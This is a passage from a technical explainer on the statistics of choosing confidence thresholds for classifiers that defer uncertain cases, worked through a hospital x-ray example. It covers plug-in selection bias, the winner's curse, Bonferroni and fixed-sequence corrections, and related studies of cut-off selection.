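Under its original limits, the hospital chose a threshold of 0.90 because the classifier made 6 errors on 140 accepted x-rays, an error rate of 4.3%, which was below the 5% limit. This is plug-in selection, which treats the measured 4.3% as the true selective error. A guarantee would have to limit how often the procedure goes wrong, for example by ensuring at most a 5% chance of choosing a threshold whose true selective error is above the limit.

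Plug-in selection does not guarantee that the chosen threshold will meet the limits on new data. The error count at any single threshold is noisy, and the hospital chooses its threshold after seeing which counts came out low, so the count at the chosen threshold is more likely to be low by chance.

### Noise at a single threshold

Suppose the hospital had only one candidate threshold, fixed in advance, and the classifier accepted 140 validation x-rays at it. The threshold passes if there are at most 7 errors, since 5% of 140 is 7. The binomial formula from the section on minimum counts gives the chance of this for any true selective error:

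| True selective error | Chance of passing a 5% limit with 140 accepted cases |
|---|---|
| 3% | 94% |
| 4% | 80% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 6% | 39% |
| 7% | 23% |
| 8% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% |

A threshold with a true error of 7% makes 40% more mistakes than the hospital allows, yet it passes the check almost one time in four. The check also rejects a good threshold, with a true error of 4%, one time in five.

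More validation data helps rule out thresholds whose true error rate is clearly over the limit. With 1,400 accepted cases and 70 allowed errors, a threshold with a true error rate of 7% passes less than 1% of the time. But a threshold with a true error rate of exactly 5% passes a little more than half the time however many cases the hospital labels, and one at 5.1% passes almost as often unless the sample is very large.

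Checking the coverage floor on validation data is also noisy. A threshold with a true coverage of 27% has about a 10% chance of accepting at least 120 of 400 validation x-rays, which would make it appear to meet the 30% floor.

The probability that a threshold that passed is bad also depends on how many of the candidates were good to begin with, so the hospital cannot read it from the table. If half of all candidate thresholds have a true error of 4% and half have 7%, about 22% of those that pass are over the limit. If only one in five has 4% and the rest have 7%, the figure is 53%. A site with a mediocre classifier should therefore trust a pass less than a site with an excellent one, even if their counts are identical.

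### Picking the threshold that looks best

With several candidates, there is a second problem. Let $\hat R_1,\dots,\hat R_K$ be the measured errors at $K$ thresholds fixed in advance, and $R_1,\dots,R_K$ the true ones. Each measured error is right on average, so $\mathbb E[\hat R_j]=R_j$. Now take the smallest of them. In every sample it is no larger than any particular $\hat R_j$:

$$\min_i \hat R_i\le \hat R_j .$$

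Taking averages on both sides gives $\mathbb E[\min_i \hat R_i]\le R_j$. This holds for every $j$, including the one with the lowest true error, so

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\min_i \hat R_i\bigr]\le \min_j R_j .$$

The two sides are equal only if one threshold has the lowest measured error in every sample. Whichever threshold the site picks, its true error is at least $\min_j R_j$. So if the site picks the threshold with the lowest measured error, that measurement is too low on average, even though each of the $K$ measurements was unbiased before the site chose among them.

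Suppose five thresholds all have a true error of 7%, and the hospital measures each on its own independent set of 140 accepted x-rays. The lowest of the five measured errors is 4.6% on average. The chance that at least one measured error meets the 5% limit is $1-0.77^5$, or 73%, compared with 23% for a single threshold.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, note that it is worst when many candidates are nearly tied for first place. A candidate that is far ahead would have won anyway, so its win is weak evidence that its score was lucky.

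The hospital's rule chooses the threshold with the most coverage among those that pass, rather than the one with the lowest error, so the bias comes from requiring the measured error to meet the limit. If a single threshold has a true error of 7%, its measured error averages 7% over all possible validation sets but only 4.2% over those in which it passes. This is close to the 4.3% the hospital measured at 0.90.

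### Nested thresholds

Assuming five independent thresholds exaggerates the problem for a normal menu of thresholds. Every x-ray accepted at 0.90 is also accepted at 0.80, so the two errors are measured on mostly the same x-rays and tend to be too low or too high together.

Suppose two thresholds have the same true error and accept $m_1$ and $m_2$ validation cases, with $m_1<m_2$. If the error on one case has variance $v$, the measured errors have variances $v/m_1$ and $v/m_2$ and covariance $v/m_2$, because only the shared cases contribute to it. Their correlation is therefore

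$$\frac{v/m_2}{\sqrt{(v/m_1)(v/m_2)}}=\sqrt{\frac{m_1}{m_2}} .$$

For 140 and 220 accepted cases, this is 0.80. If both thresholds have a true error of 7%, the stricter one passes 23% of the time and the looser one 15% of the time. At least one would pass 34% of the time on separate samples, but 26% of the time on the same nested sample, because the looser threshold adds only 80 x-rays to the 140 that both accept. The second candidate still makes a mistake more likely, but by much less than an independent one would.

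The independent case does occur in practice, though, when a site repeats the test on new data. If the hospital tests a threshold with a true error of 7%, sees it fail, and tries again with a fresh validation split each time, it has a 73% chance of a pass within five attempts. Readers of a report that mentions only the last split would not know about the earlier attempts.

*Replicable Conformal Prediction* (Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis, 2026) shows that even a method with a real guarantee can lose it if someone draws several calibration samples and keeps the one with the most favourable threshold. Conformal prediction gives each case a set of possible classes, and uses held-out calibration cases to set a threshold so that the sets include the true class with a chosen probability. By the paper's formula, with a target of 95%, 400 calibration cases and 20 draws, the sets would include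 the true class only about 93% of the time. An auditor who checks only whether the method could have produced the final threshold cannot detect this selection.

### Confidence bounds calculated after the choice

Reporting a 95% confidence bound next to the measured error would not fix these problems, because the 95% applies only to a threshold that the hospital fixed before it counted any errors. This limit applies to the upper bound of 8.3% for 6 errors in 140 cases.

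In the earlier example, five independent thresholds each have a true error of 7%. At any one of them, the bound is below 7% only if there are at most 4 errors, which happens 2.9% of the time, within the 5% that the bound allows. But if the hospital calculates the bound for whichever threshold had the fewest errors, the bound is too low whenever any of the five had at most 4, which happens 14% of the time. With twenty such thresholds, it happens 44% of the time, so a bound labelled 95% would be correct only 56% of the time.

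The limit on measured error also restricts which bounds the hospital can see. A threshold with 140 accepted cases passes only if it has at most 7 errors, and the bound for 7 errors is 9.2%, so the bound for a passing threshold of this size is never above 9.2%, whatever the true error is. If the true error is 10%, the threshold passes only 3% of the time, but the bound is too low every time it does. This is harmless for one threshold fixed in advance, because the bound is allowed to be wrong 5% of the time. But a site that tries such thresholds until one passes will always report a bound that is too low.

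One repair is to make the bounds for all the candidates hold at once. As Zrnic and Fithian explain, if there are $m$ candidates and each gets an interval with an error chance of $\alpha/m$, all the intervals are correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee covers the chosen candidate's interval, however the site chose. For six thresholds, this raises the hospital's bound for 6 errors in 140 cases from 8.3% to 10.3%.

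The candidates have to be fixed without looking at the data, however, and this condition is easy to break. Yu, Niu and He (2026), in *Answer-Level Trust Selection for Physical Vision-Language Reasoning*, study AI models that estimate quantities such as speed and duration from video. Their method scores how far each answer can be trusted, and sets separate acceptance rules for different kinds of event on a validation split. For a rule that accepts $n$ validation answers, out of $K$ candidate rules in total, they calculate

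$$\overline R=\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the formula is an upper bound on the true selective risk of every candidate at once, provided that the full list of candidates is fixed independently of the sample. Their experiments did not meet this condition, because some of the acceptance thresholds came from the same validation data. They therefore call the formula "a conservative screening statistic" and describe their test results as empirical evidence, not as a guarantee.

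When the candidate thresholds depend on the data, $K$ no longer counts every threshold that could have been a candidate. If the hospital adds 0.86 to its menu after looking at its scores and errors, the menu has seven thresholds. But the hospital would have added 0.85 or 0.87 instead if the errors had fallen differently, and setting $K=7$ leaves out those alternatives.

As a screening tool, the formula is still useful, because it penalises thresholds with few accepted cases. The hospital fixed its six thresholds in advance, so for its menu the formula also gives valid bounds. With $\delta=0.05$, they are:

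| Threshold | Accepted cases | Measured error | Screening statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 400 | 12.0% | 19.7% |
| 0.70 | 300 | 8.0% | 16.9% |
| 0.80 | 220 | 5.9% | 16.3% |
| 0.90 | 140 | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| 0.95 | 60 | 1.7% | 21.6% |
| 0.99 | 12 | 0.0% | 44.7% |

The order is quite different from that of the measured errors. The threshold of 0.99 moves from first to last, and 0.80 ranks slightly ahead of 0.90. But all six values are more than three times the 5% limit, so they give the hospital no assurance that any of its thresholds meets that limit.

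### Why floors and minimum counts do not repair this

A coverage floor and a minimum-sample rule both count accepted cases without using the labels. They usefully remove the thresholds where chance has the most influence on measured error, but they don't reduce its influence at the remaining thresholds.

In the example with five thresholds at 7%, each threshold accepts 140 x-rays. If these come from splits of 400, all five thresholds meet the 30% floor and the minimum of 50 cases, but the chance that at least one passes the error limit is still 73%.

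A higher minimum count reduces the noise, as the section on minimum counts showed, but with any fixed minimum, a threshold can have a true error slightly above the limit and still pass about half the time. The site would need to require a measured error some distance below the limit, which neither rule does.

Adding more limits of this kind makes the list of feasible points shorter, but each limit is one more comparison with an estimate.

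### Cut-offs for depression questionnaires

Medical researchers have studied this problem for years, because many diagnostic tests produce a score and need a cut-off for a positive result. The statistics of choosing that cut-off are the same, although it separates two diagnoses rather than accepted cases from deferred ones.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) tested it on data from real patients in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They had answers to the PHQ-9, a nine-question questionnaire, from 44,503 people in 100 earlier studies, of whom 4,541 had major depression according to a diagnostic interview. They treated this whole collection as the population, so they knew the true accuracy of every cut-off. The best cut-off, meaning the one with the highest Youden index, was a score of 8 or higher. The Youden index is sensitivity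 (here the share of people with depression who test positive) plus specificity (the share of people without it who test negative) minus 1.

They then drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people and, in each one, picked the cut-off with the highest Youden index, as a small study would. They did the same with samples of 200, 500 and 1,000.

| People per sample | Range of chosen cut-offs | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
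|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 1.8 points |

Specificity stayed within one percentage point of its true value. This difference makes sense because only about 10% of the population had depression. A sample of 100 has around 10 people with depression and 90 without, so the estimate of sensitivity is much noisier, and a search for the best cut-off is more likely to pick one whose sensitivity is high by chance. A deferring classifier has the same problem whenever an estimate is based on few cases.

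Levis and colleagues also measured accuracy in the same small samples with the cut-off fixed at 8 in advance. The individual estimates were as noisy as before, but they were unbiased on average and were too high about as often as too low. This is good evidence that the overstatement came from choosing the cut-off and not from small samples alone.

An earlier study, which Levis and colleagues summarise, did the same with 13,255 people who had taken a questionnaire for depression around childbirth. Samples of 100 overstated sensitivity by an average of 7 points, and samples of 1,000 by 1 point, so the size of the effect does not seem specific to one questionnaire.

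Published studies are usually closer to the small end of this range. A review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires found a median sample of 194 people, with about 20 cases of depression. In 76% of the studies, the best cut-off differed from the standard one, and 40% of those studies recommended the new cut-off for their own population. With only about 20 cases, a sample would often produce a different cut-off by chance, though some of these populations may really have needed one.

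Leeflang and colleagues (2008) found in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values* that the bias was greatest in small studies, and that the distribution of test scores made little difference for a given sample size. More robust ways of choosing the cut-off reduced the bias, but they performed worse when their assumptions were false and still needed large samples for reliable estimates.

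### When a million cases are too few

The number of cases that matters is the number behind the estimate, which can be far smaller than the size of the dataset. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, give an extreme example. The F1 score measures how well a classifier finds a rare class. If it finds $tp$ members of the class, misses $fn$ and raises $fp$ false alarms, then

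$$F_1=\frac{2\,tp}{2\,tp+fp+fn} .$$

The researchers prove that when a classifier's scores are pure noise, the threshold with the highest expected F1 labels every case positive. That threshold is useless in practice, but the proof means we know the correct answer to the search.

A search on data often chooses a threshold that doesn't label every case positive. Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases are positive. Labelling every case positive gives an F1 of 0.002. If the highest-scoring case happens to be positive, a threshold that accepts only that case has an F1 of 0.02, ten times as high. The chance of this is only one in a thousand, but the search also tries thresholds that accept the top two cases, the top three and so on, and any of them can score well by chance.

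Lipton and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of a million cases each for several base rates. As the positive class became rarer, the search switched from labelling almost everything positive to labelling almost nothing positive. They calculated that the danger lasts until the number of cases exceeds about $(1-b)/b^2$, where $b$ is the share of positives, which is about a million when one case in a thousand is positive.

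Plain accuracy is a much more reliable basis for choosing a threshold than F1. Every case counts towards accuracy at every threshold, so the chance of choosing the wrong threshold from a fixed list falls exponentially with the number of cases, and the wrong choices are mostly close to the right one. Selective error is more like F1, because a strict threshold leaves few cases to measure it on. This is why a minimum-sample rule helps.

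### Promised improvements that do not exist

The winner's curse can also create an apparent benefit where there is none. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported how much a data-driven policy would improve decisions, such as which customers should get a discount. All but two used a statistical model to estimate the outcomes of decisions that nobody had made.

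The researchers simulated one such problem, the assignment of refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method still estimated employment gains of around 60%, within the range of 22–75% reported in published studies of refugee assignment. The false gains arise because the optimisation picks decisions that the model rates too highly, and the evaluation then relies on a model with similar faults.

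This evidence applies only partly to the hospital, which has the correct diagnosis for every validation x-ray and so can count errors at any threshold without a model. Bastani and colleagues say that when estimates are unbiased to begin with, choosing on one part of the data and evaluating on another is enough. In the cases they criticise, splitting the data does not help, because the models for both parts can err in the same direction.

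A hospital might use a model to predict how radiologists would have read x-rays they never saw, so that it could estimate the combined errors of the classifier and the radiologists at each threshold. Choosing the threshold that minimises this estimate would favour thresholds where the model is too optimistic about the classifier or the radiologists. Testing the threshold on new x-rays would not reveal the mistake if the same kind of model filled in the missing readings.

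The criticism also doesn't prove that the real refugee policies were worthless. The team behind one of them has since estimated its gains without such a model. A method that estimates a 60% benefit when the true benefit is zero leaves a policy's actual benefit unknown, and in some cases that benefit may be substantial.

### Choosing on the test data

A site that chooses its threshold on the validation split can roughly estimate the resulting bias by comparing that threshold's results on the validation and test splits. It can't make this comparison if it chooses the threshold on the test split.

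For example, *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* searches for its thresholds on the test data, which are speech recordings. For each target accuracy, it reports the share of those recordings that the classifier both accepted and got right. Because each threshold was chosen so that the accepted recordings would meet the target, the results can't show whether it would meet the target on other recordings.

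The reported shares also vary more between training runs as the target becomes stricter. For the standard classifier in the paper, two standard deviations across five runs was 0.6 percentage points at a target of 99.0% and 2.4 points at 99.9%. One of the alternatives varied by 14 points at 99.9%. At that target, only one accepted recording in a thousand may be wrong, so a few confident mistakes can change the threshold a lot.

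The bias partly cancels when the paper compares ways of training a classifier, because all the versions benefit from the same kind of selection. However, versions with noisier results may benefit more.

### How quickly more data helps

Plug-in selection does have a good defence, because a threshold is a single number and is hard to overfit badly. It can only move a cut up or down a list whose order is already fixed, whereas a neural network with millions of parameters can memorise its training data. With enough validation cases, the measured error at every threshold will be close to the true error, so the threshold that looks best will be nearly the best.

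Hoeffding's inequality shows how fast this happens. For one threshold with $m$ accepted cases, the chance that the measured error differs from the true error by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that this happens at any of $K$ thresholds is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is called the union bound. If each threshold has at least $m$ accepted cases, the sum is at most $2Ke^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

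$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

With 95% confidence, every measured error is then within $\varepsilon$ of the true one:

| Accepted cases at each threshold | One threshold | Six thresholds | 400 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | ±11.5 points | ±14.0 points | ±18.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±5.2 points | ±7.0 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±1.7 points | ±2.2 points |

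The number of thresholds affects the margin much less than the number of cases does, because $K$ appears only inside a logarithm. Going from one threshold to 400 widens the margin by about 60%, while cutting the accepted cases from 10,000 to 140 makes it more than eight times as wide. If the program takes its candidate thresholds from the observed scores, the simple union bound does not strictly apply, because the candidates depend on the data. But a sorted list of $n$ cases can be cut in at most $n+1$ places, and learning theory provides similar margins that also grow slowly with the number of possible cuts.

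Suppose the site chooses the threshold with the most measured coverage among those with a measured error of at most $\lambda$. If every measured error is within $\varepsilon$ of the true error, the chosen threshold has a true error of at most $\lambda+\varepsilon$. It also has at least as much measured coverage as any candidate with a true error of at most $\lambda-\varepsilon$, because all such candidates meet the measured limit. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less the site loses by treating its estimates as the truth.

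For the hospital's 140 x-rays, a margin of 14 points around 4.3% is too wide to be useful. Hoeffding's inequality makes the margin wider than necessary here because it allows for any error rate, including rates near 50%, where counts vary most. The exact corrected bound of 10.3% is much tighter, though still twice the limit. With 10,000 accepted x-rays and the same measured error of 4.3%, the corrected bound for six thresholds would be about 4.8%, so the threshold chosen by plug-in selection would also have passed a proper test.

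However, more data reduces the size of a typical violation faster than the number of violations. A search over finely spaced thresholds for the most coverage tends to stop close to the limit, where a threshold is about as likely to be slightly over as slightly under. With 10,000 accepted cases and a 5.0% limit, the true error might be 5.2%, but it could exceed the limit half the time or more. This probably partly explains why the thresholds in *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* missed their target on more than half of the random splits, and why the search for the most coverage did worse than a fixed coverage in the study from West China Hospital.

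Plug-in selection on several thousand accepted cases is a reasonable heuristic if 5% is a planning figure and 5.3% would be acceptable. If 5% is a contractual or safety limit, the site needs a procedure that controls how often it exceeds the limit, such as a corrected test or a Neyman–Pearson method, which limits the chance that the rate of one type of error exceeds a set cap.

The heuristic is also safer when few candidates are close to passing. At 0.50, the hospital's classifier made 48 errors in 400, and a threshold with a true error near 12% would have practically no chance of passing a 5% limit. At 0.70, a threshold with a true error of 8% would pass about 3% of the time. Zrnic and Fithian use this idea in a correction that assigns most of its error allowance to the closest competitors. When the winner is far ahead of the rest, their interval is almost the same as the ordinary one. Their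 method is for choosing the candidate with the best measured value, so it doesn't directly fit the hospital's rule, but it supports the intuition that a clear winner needs less correction.

The hospital has too few accepted x-rays to rely on any of this. Still, 0.90 is a sensible candidate, because no other threshold on the menu met the limits and its measured error was fairly low. The hospital can fix 0.90 now and count the errors on new x-rays. The ordinary 95% bound is valid for those x-rays because they played no part in the choice.

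## What would give a guarantee, and what does it cost?

Statisticians offer two kinds of guarantee for a procedure that chooses a threshold, and they support quite different claims about the one threshold a site uses.

### Two kinds of promise

The validation cases are a random draw, so the chosen threshold $\hat t$ is random too. Let $\lambda$ be the limit on selective error and $\delta$ a small probability of failure. The stronger promise is

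$$\Pr[R(\hat t)\le\lambda]\ge 1-\delta,$$

where the probability is over validation draws. A procedure also keeps this promise when it returns no threshold at all. The weaker promise is

$$\Pr[h(X)\ne Y\mid s(X)\ge\hat t\,]\le\lambda,$$

where the probability covers the validation draw and the new case together. It limits the error averaged over draws.

Imagine 100 hospitals that each draw their own validation x-rays and follow the same procedure, with $\lambda$ and $\delta$ both at 5%. Under the stronger promise, on average at most 5 hospitals would choose a threshold with a true error above 5%. Under the weaker one, 50 hospitals could have a true error of 3% and the other 50 a true error of 7%. If they all accept equally many x-rays, the classifier is wrong on 5% of all accepted x-rays, so the promise holds even though half the hospitals are over the limit.

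With the stronger promise, a single hospital can say that its procedure will deploy a threshold with a true error above the limit at most 5% of the time. With the weaker promise, it can say very little about its own threshold, because even if coverage is similar in every draw, an average error of 5% still allows a true error of 10% in half the draws.

The probability that a certified threshold is good depends on how many of the candidate thresholds were good to begin with, so even the stronger guarantee does not mean that this probability is 95%.

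The methods below all assume that validation cases and future cases are drawn independently from the same source, or at least that they are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so a certificate does not cover a site whose cases change.

### Choosing on some cases and testing on others

The simplest way to get the stronger promise is to choose the threshold on one part of the data and test it on another. The site picks a threshold on the first part by any rule and freezes it. It then counts errors among the accepted cases in the second part, calculates the exact binomial bound, and uses the threshold only if the bound is within the limit. Baghi (2026) proves in *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* that this procedure needs no correction for the number of candidate thresholds and no assumption about how the error changes with the threshold.

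Baghi applied this to a three-stage system that reads electrocardiograms and adds recording leads when its confidence is low. Each stage had its own threshold and its own test, with a 10% error limit and a 10% failure probability. The system gave answers for 71.2% of held-out patients and disagreed with the cardiologist's diagnosis on 7.4% of those. A stage with too few cases to pass its test would have given no answers. Because the failure probability applies to each stage separately, the chance that at least one of the three guarantees fails could be as high as 30%. On other datasets, Baghi found that requiring one guarantee to hold for every group at once, instead of a separate guarantee for each group, reduced the share of answered cases from 35.0% to 30.5%.

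Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, calls a similar procedure Calibrate-and-Audit. It sets the thresholds on one split, then uses an independent audit split to measure how often the frozen system commits to an answer, defers, or commits and is wrong. Each audit case is then a trial with a fixed probability of error, so the exact binomial interval is valid. The site decides whether the resulting interval is acceptable. Zwart limits the guarantee to one system and one rate declared beforehand, and treats comparisons between settings as planning. Zwart's error rate is a share of all cases, so a site with a limit on selective error should instead calculate errors as a share of accepted cases.

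Zwart also distinguishes the long-run error rate from the number of errors in the next batch. Even a correct certificate does not limit the number of errors in a particular week. If the true error rate is exactly 5%, the classifier makes more than 5 errors in 38% of batches of 100 accepted cases.

The procedure in *READY or Not* instead certifies the reliability of the agent and its human reviewers together, which is one minus the combined error $E(t)$ from the first section. A frozen policy qualifies only if a lower confidence bound on this reliability reaches the target. Otherwise, the procedure labels the policy as not qualified or as lacking evidence.

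Often nobody has measured the reviewers' accuracy on the deferred cases, $a_h$. Researchers then assume a value, state it with the result, and calculate the lowest value at which the policy would still qualify. At the hospital's threshold of 0.90, the classifier defers 260 of the 400 x-rays and reads 134 of the rest correctly. If the hospital wanted 92% of all readings to be right, the radiologists would have to be right on 90% of the deferred x-rays, before any allowance for sampling error.

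The paper's trial covered 16 agent systems that answered audit questions about 750 patient records. Working alone, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 answered 72.8% and 72.5% of the cases correctly. For GPT-5.4 to qualify at a 76% target, people had to review 39.2% of its cases, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. This certificate doesn't set a specific limit on selective error, which can be well above 5% if the reviewers are good enough.

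### The price of one test

The number of new accepted x-rays that the hospital needs for a test of 0.90 depends mostly on the distance between the true error $R$ and the limit. To pass, the measured error has to be about 1.645 standard errors below the limit, and for an even chance of that the true error has to be about that far below it. This gives

$$m\approx\frac{1.645^2\,\lambda(1-\lambda)}{(\lambda-R)^2}$$

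accepted cases. Halving the distance quadruples the price. The approximation is poor when few errors are allowed, so the figures below come from binomial calculations and are rounded where they are large.

| True selective error | Accepted cases for about an even chance of passing | For about an 80% chance or better |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59 | 124 |
| 2% | 124 | 234 |
| 3% | 320 | 650 |
| 4% | 1,300 | 2,800 |
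| 4.3% (6 in 140) | 2,600 | 5,500 |

If the true error rate on accepted x-rays at a threshold of 0.90 is 4.3%, the threshold has a 51% chance of passing a test on 2,600 accepted x-rays that allows at most 111 errors. At 35% coverage, the hospital would have to collect about 7,400 x-rays to run that test. For an 80% chance of passing, it would have to collect nearly 16,000. Few hospitals would label that many x-rays to certify a threshold whose margin is already known to be small.

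### Correcting for the menu

A site can also choose and certify on the same cases if it makes the tests strict enough to allow for the choice. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, treat each threshold on a fixed menu as a hypothesis, namely that its true error is above the limit. Certifying the threshold means rejecting that hypothesis. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each threshold, calculate a p-value, the probability of counting so few errors if the true error were exactly at the limit. For plain right-or-wrong errors this is the binomial tail from the section on minimum counts.
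2. Apply a rule that keeps the chance of even one false certification at or below $\delta$.
3. Choose any threshold from the certified list, for example the one with the most coverage.

Step 3 can reuse the same data to choose a threshold, because the guarantee holds for every threshold on the list at once. If the list is empty, the procedure certifies no threshold.

The simplest rule for step 2 is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each of $K$ thresholds a failure allowance of $\delta/K$. With six thresholds and $\delta=0.05$, the p-value has to be at most 0.0083.

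| Threshold | Accepted cases | Errors | p-value | Errors allowed in a single test | Errors allowed with six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 400 | 48 | 1.00 | 12 | 9 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 24 | 0.99 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 220 | 13 | 0.79 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 140 | 6 | 0.45 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 0.19 | 0 | cannot pass |
| 0.99 | 12 | 0 | 0.54 | cannot pass | cannot pass |

None of the six thresholds passes, even without the correction. The smallest p-value is 0.19, at a threshold whose coverage is below the floor. With the correction, a threshold with no errors needs at least 94 cases to pass, up from 59. The 0.95 threshold has fewer than 94, so it could not pass even with no errors.

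Testing more thresholds increases the required sample size less than one might expect. With 1,001 thresholds, 194 accepted x-rays are enough to certify one if the classifier makes no errors on them. The number of thresholds matters more when the true error is close to the limit. If the true error at the 0.90 threshold is 4.3%, the hospital would need about 5,300 accepted x-rays for an even chance of certifying it with six tests, compared with 2,600 for a single test.

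The same method can also test the coverage floor. With 140 of 400 cases accepted, the p-value for coverage below 30% is about 0.02. For each threshold, the site takes the larger of the two p-values, here 0.45. It needs no further correction for having two limits, because a threshold that breaks a limit can pass only if the test for that limit gives a false result.

### Testing in a fixed order

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing the 5% allowance among the thresholds. The site orders its thresholds before it counts errors, usually from the strictest down, then tests each in turn at the full 5%. It stops at the first failure and certifies every threshold that passed.

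This is valid because the procedure can certify a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one in the order, and the test for that one gives a false pass at most 5% of the time. Later bad thresholds add nothing to the risk, because the procedure reaches them only after that false pass.

The sequence for the hospital's menu of thresholds starts at 0.99, where 12 error-free x-rays give a p-value of 0.54, so it stops before testing 0.90. Any starting threshold with fewer than 59 accepted cases fails the test even with no errors. Starting at 0.95 isn't much better. With 60 accepted cases the test allows no errors, so a threshold with a true error of 1% would fail and end the sequence 45% of the time.

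The hospital needs at least 30% coverage, so it could sensibly start at 0.90. If it had counted 2 errors there, it would have certified 0.90 and moved on to 0.80, where it could allow 5 errors. Bonferroni would have allowed only 1 error at 0.90. The hospital actually counted 6 errors at 0.90, so it stops there without certifying any threshold.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their methods on selective classification of ImageNet photographs, with a 15% error limit and a 10% failure probability. They started with a grid of 1,001 thresholds and removed those that accepted fewer than 25 cases. A minimum of 25 is workable there because 15 error-free cases are enough to pass, but the hospital's limits are stricter, so it would need a much higher minimum. A site can choose its starting threshold using the number of cases accepted in older, unlabelled data, which keeps the choice independent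 of the errors it will count.

If the best starting point is unclear, the site can start at several thresholds and divide the 5% among them. More generally, each threshold can be given a share of the 5%, which moves to neighbouring thresholds once that threshold is certified. Across their experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that fixed sequences certified considerably more than Bonferroni. A bound that holds for every possible threshold at once was much less successful, which they attribute to it solving a harder problem than the site needs to solve.

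### A binary search from 2017

An earlier method, from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017), runs a binary search over the observed confidence scores. It sorts the $n$ labelled cases by confidence and starts with the threshold that accepts about half of them. At each step it calculates the exact binomial bound on the error, then moves to a threshold that accepts more cases if the bound is below the limit, and fewer otherwise. The search stops after $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ steps. The method is meant to give the stronger guarantee by allowing each step's bound a failure probability of $\delta$ divided by the number of steps.

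For 400 x-rays, the search has nine steps, and a threshold must accept at least 102 x-rays to pass, even with no errors. The first step accepts 200 x-rays, which include at least 6 errors according to the hospital's table, and the test allows only 2. The second step accepts 100, which is too few to pass. If no scores are tied, the search continues to stricter thresholds and ends at one that accepts only the highest-scoring x-ray, with an upper bound of 99.4% on its error rate. The algorithm returns this threshold and its bound without reporting a failure, so the site has to compare the bound with its limit before using the threshold.

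The proof has a gap because it applies the binomial bound at each step as if the threshold had been fixed in advance, and then adds up nine failure probabilities. Each threshold is actually an observed score, and from the second step on, the errors already counted decide which score comes next. Using a score of a given rank does little harm by itself, because the cases above that rank are still random draws from those that score higher. The dependence on earlier errors is more serious, because the data determine which nine of 400 possible thresholds the search visits. A cautious site would divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds the search could reach, which raises the error-free minimum from 102 to 176, or would fix a short list of thresholds in advance and use Learn then Test.

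The paper's best-known result is for ImageNet, where an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses. Geifman and El-Yaniv reported a guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that the error would be at most 2% at almost 60% coverage. On about 25,000 images not used to choose the threshold, the error was 1.89% at 59.4% coverage, which is below the 2% limit.

However, the printed figures do not seem to support the stated confidence. On the search data, the classifier had an error of 1.81% at 59.4% coverage, or roughly 269 errors among 14,800 accepted images. With 99.9% confidence and 15 steps, the paper's formula gives a bound of about 2.3%. If the true error were exactly 2%, a count this low would occur about 5% of the time, much more often than the 0.1% that 99.9% confidence allows. The result was an impressive early demonstration of selective classification,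 but the 99.9% figure needs rechecking before anyone relies on it.

### Limiting one kind of error

Some error rates never fall as a site moves its threshold in one direction, which makes them easier to certify. Neyman–Pearson classification uses this to cap one type of error, such as missed fractures, while keeping the other as low as possible.

Suppose the classifier gives each x-ray a fracture score. The hospital lets it report x-rays below $t$ as normal and sends the others to a radiologist. A higher $t$ saves more work, but the share of fractures that fall below it can only rise. The hospital collects $n$ x-rays with fractures that played no part in training, sorts their scores, and sets $t$ at the $k$-th lowest. If the scores are continuous, the chance that more than a share $\lambda$ of all future fractures will score below $t$ is

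$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{j}\lambda^j(1-\lambda)^{n-j}.$$

For $k=1$, the lowest of the $n$ scores is too high only if none of these fractures belongs to the lowest-scoring 5% of all fractures, which has probability $0.95^n$. This probability is below 5% when there are at least 59 fractures. With 93 fractures the hospital can use the second-lowest score, and with 124 the third-lowest.

These are the same numbers as for a single test of selective error, but here the hospital can search every threshold without correcting for multiple tests. This works because the miss rate never falls as $t$ rises, so every threshold below a safe one is also safe. A hospital with only 40 fractures has no valid threshold at 95% confidence and would have to send every x-ray to a radiologist.

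This guarantee is the stronger kind, but like the sensitivity requirement in the radiotherapy study, it limits the share of fractures that pass without review, not the selective error.

### Promises about the average

Selective error can rise or fall as the threshold becomes stricter, so a shortcut that assumes it moves in only one direction is not available. Some recent methods try to avoid the drawbacks of strict tests by offering only a weaker guarantee.

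Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, start from the fact that selective error is at most $\lambda$ when the expected number of accepted errors is at most $\lambda$ times the expected number of accepted cases. Their method, called linear expectation constraints, adds one imaginary error and allows a threshold with $k$ errors in $m$ accepted cases if

$$k+1\le\lambda m.$$

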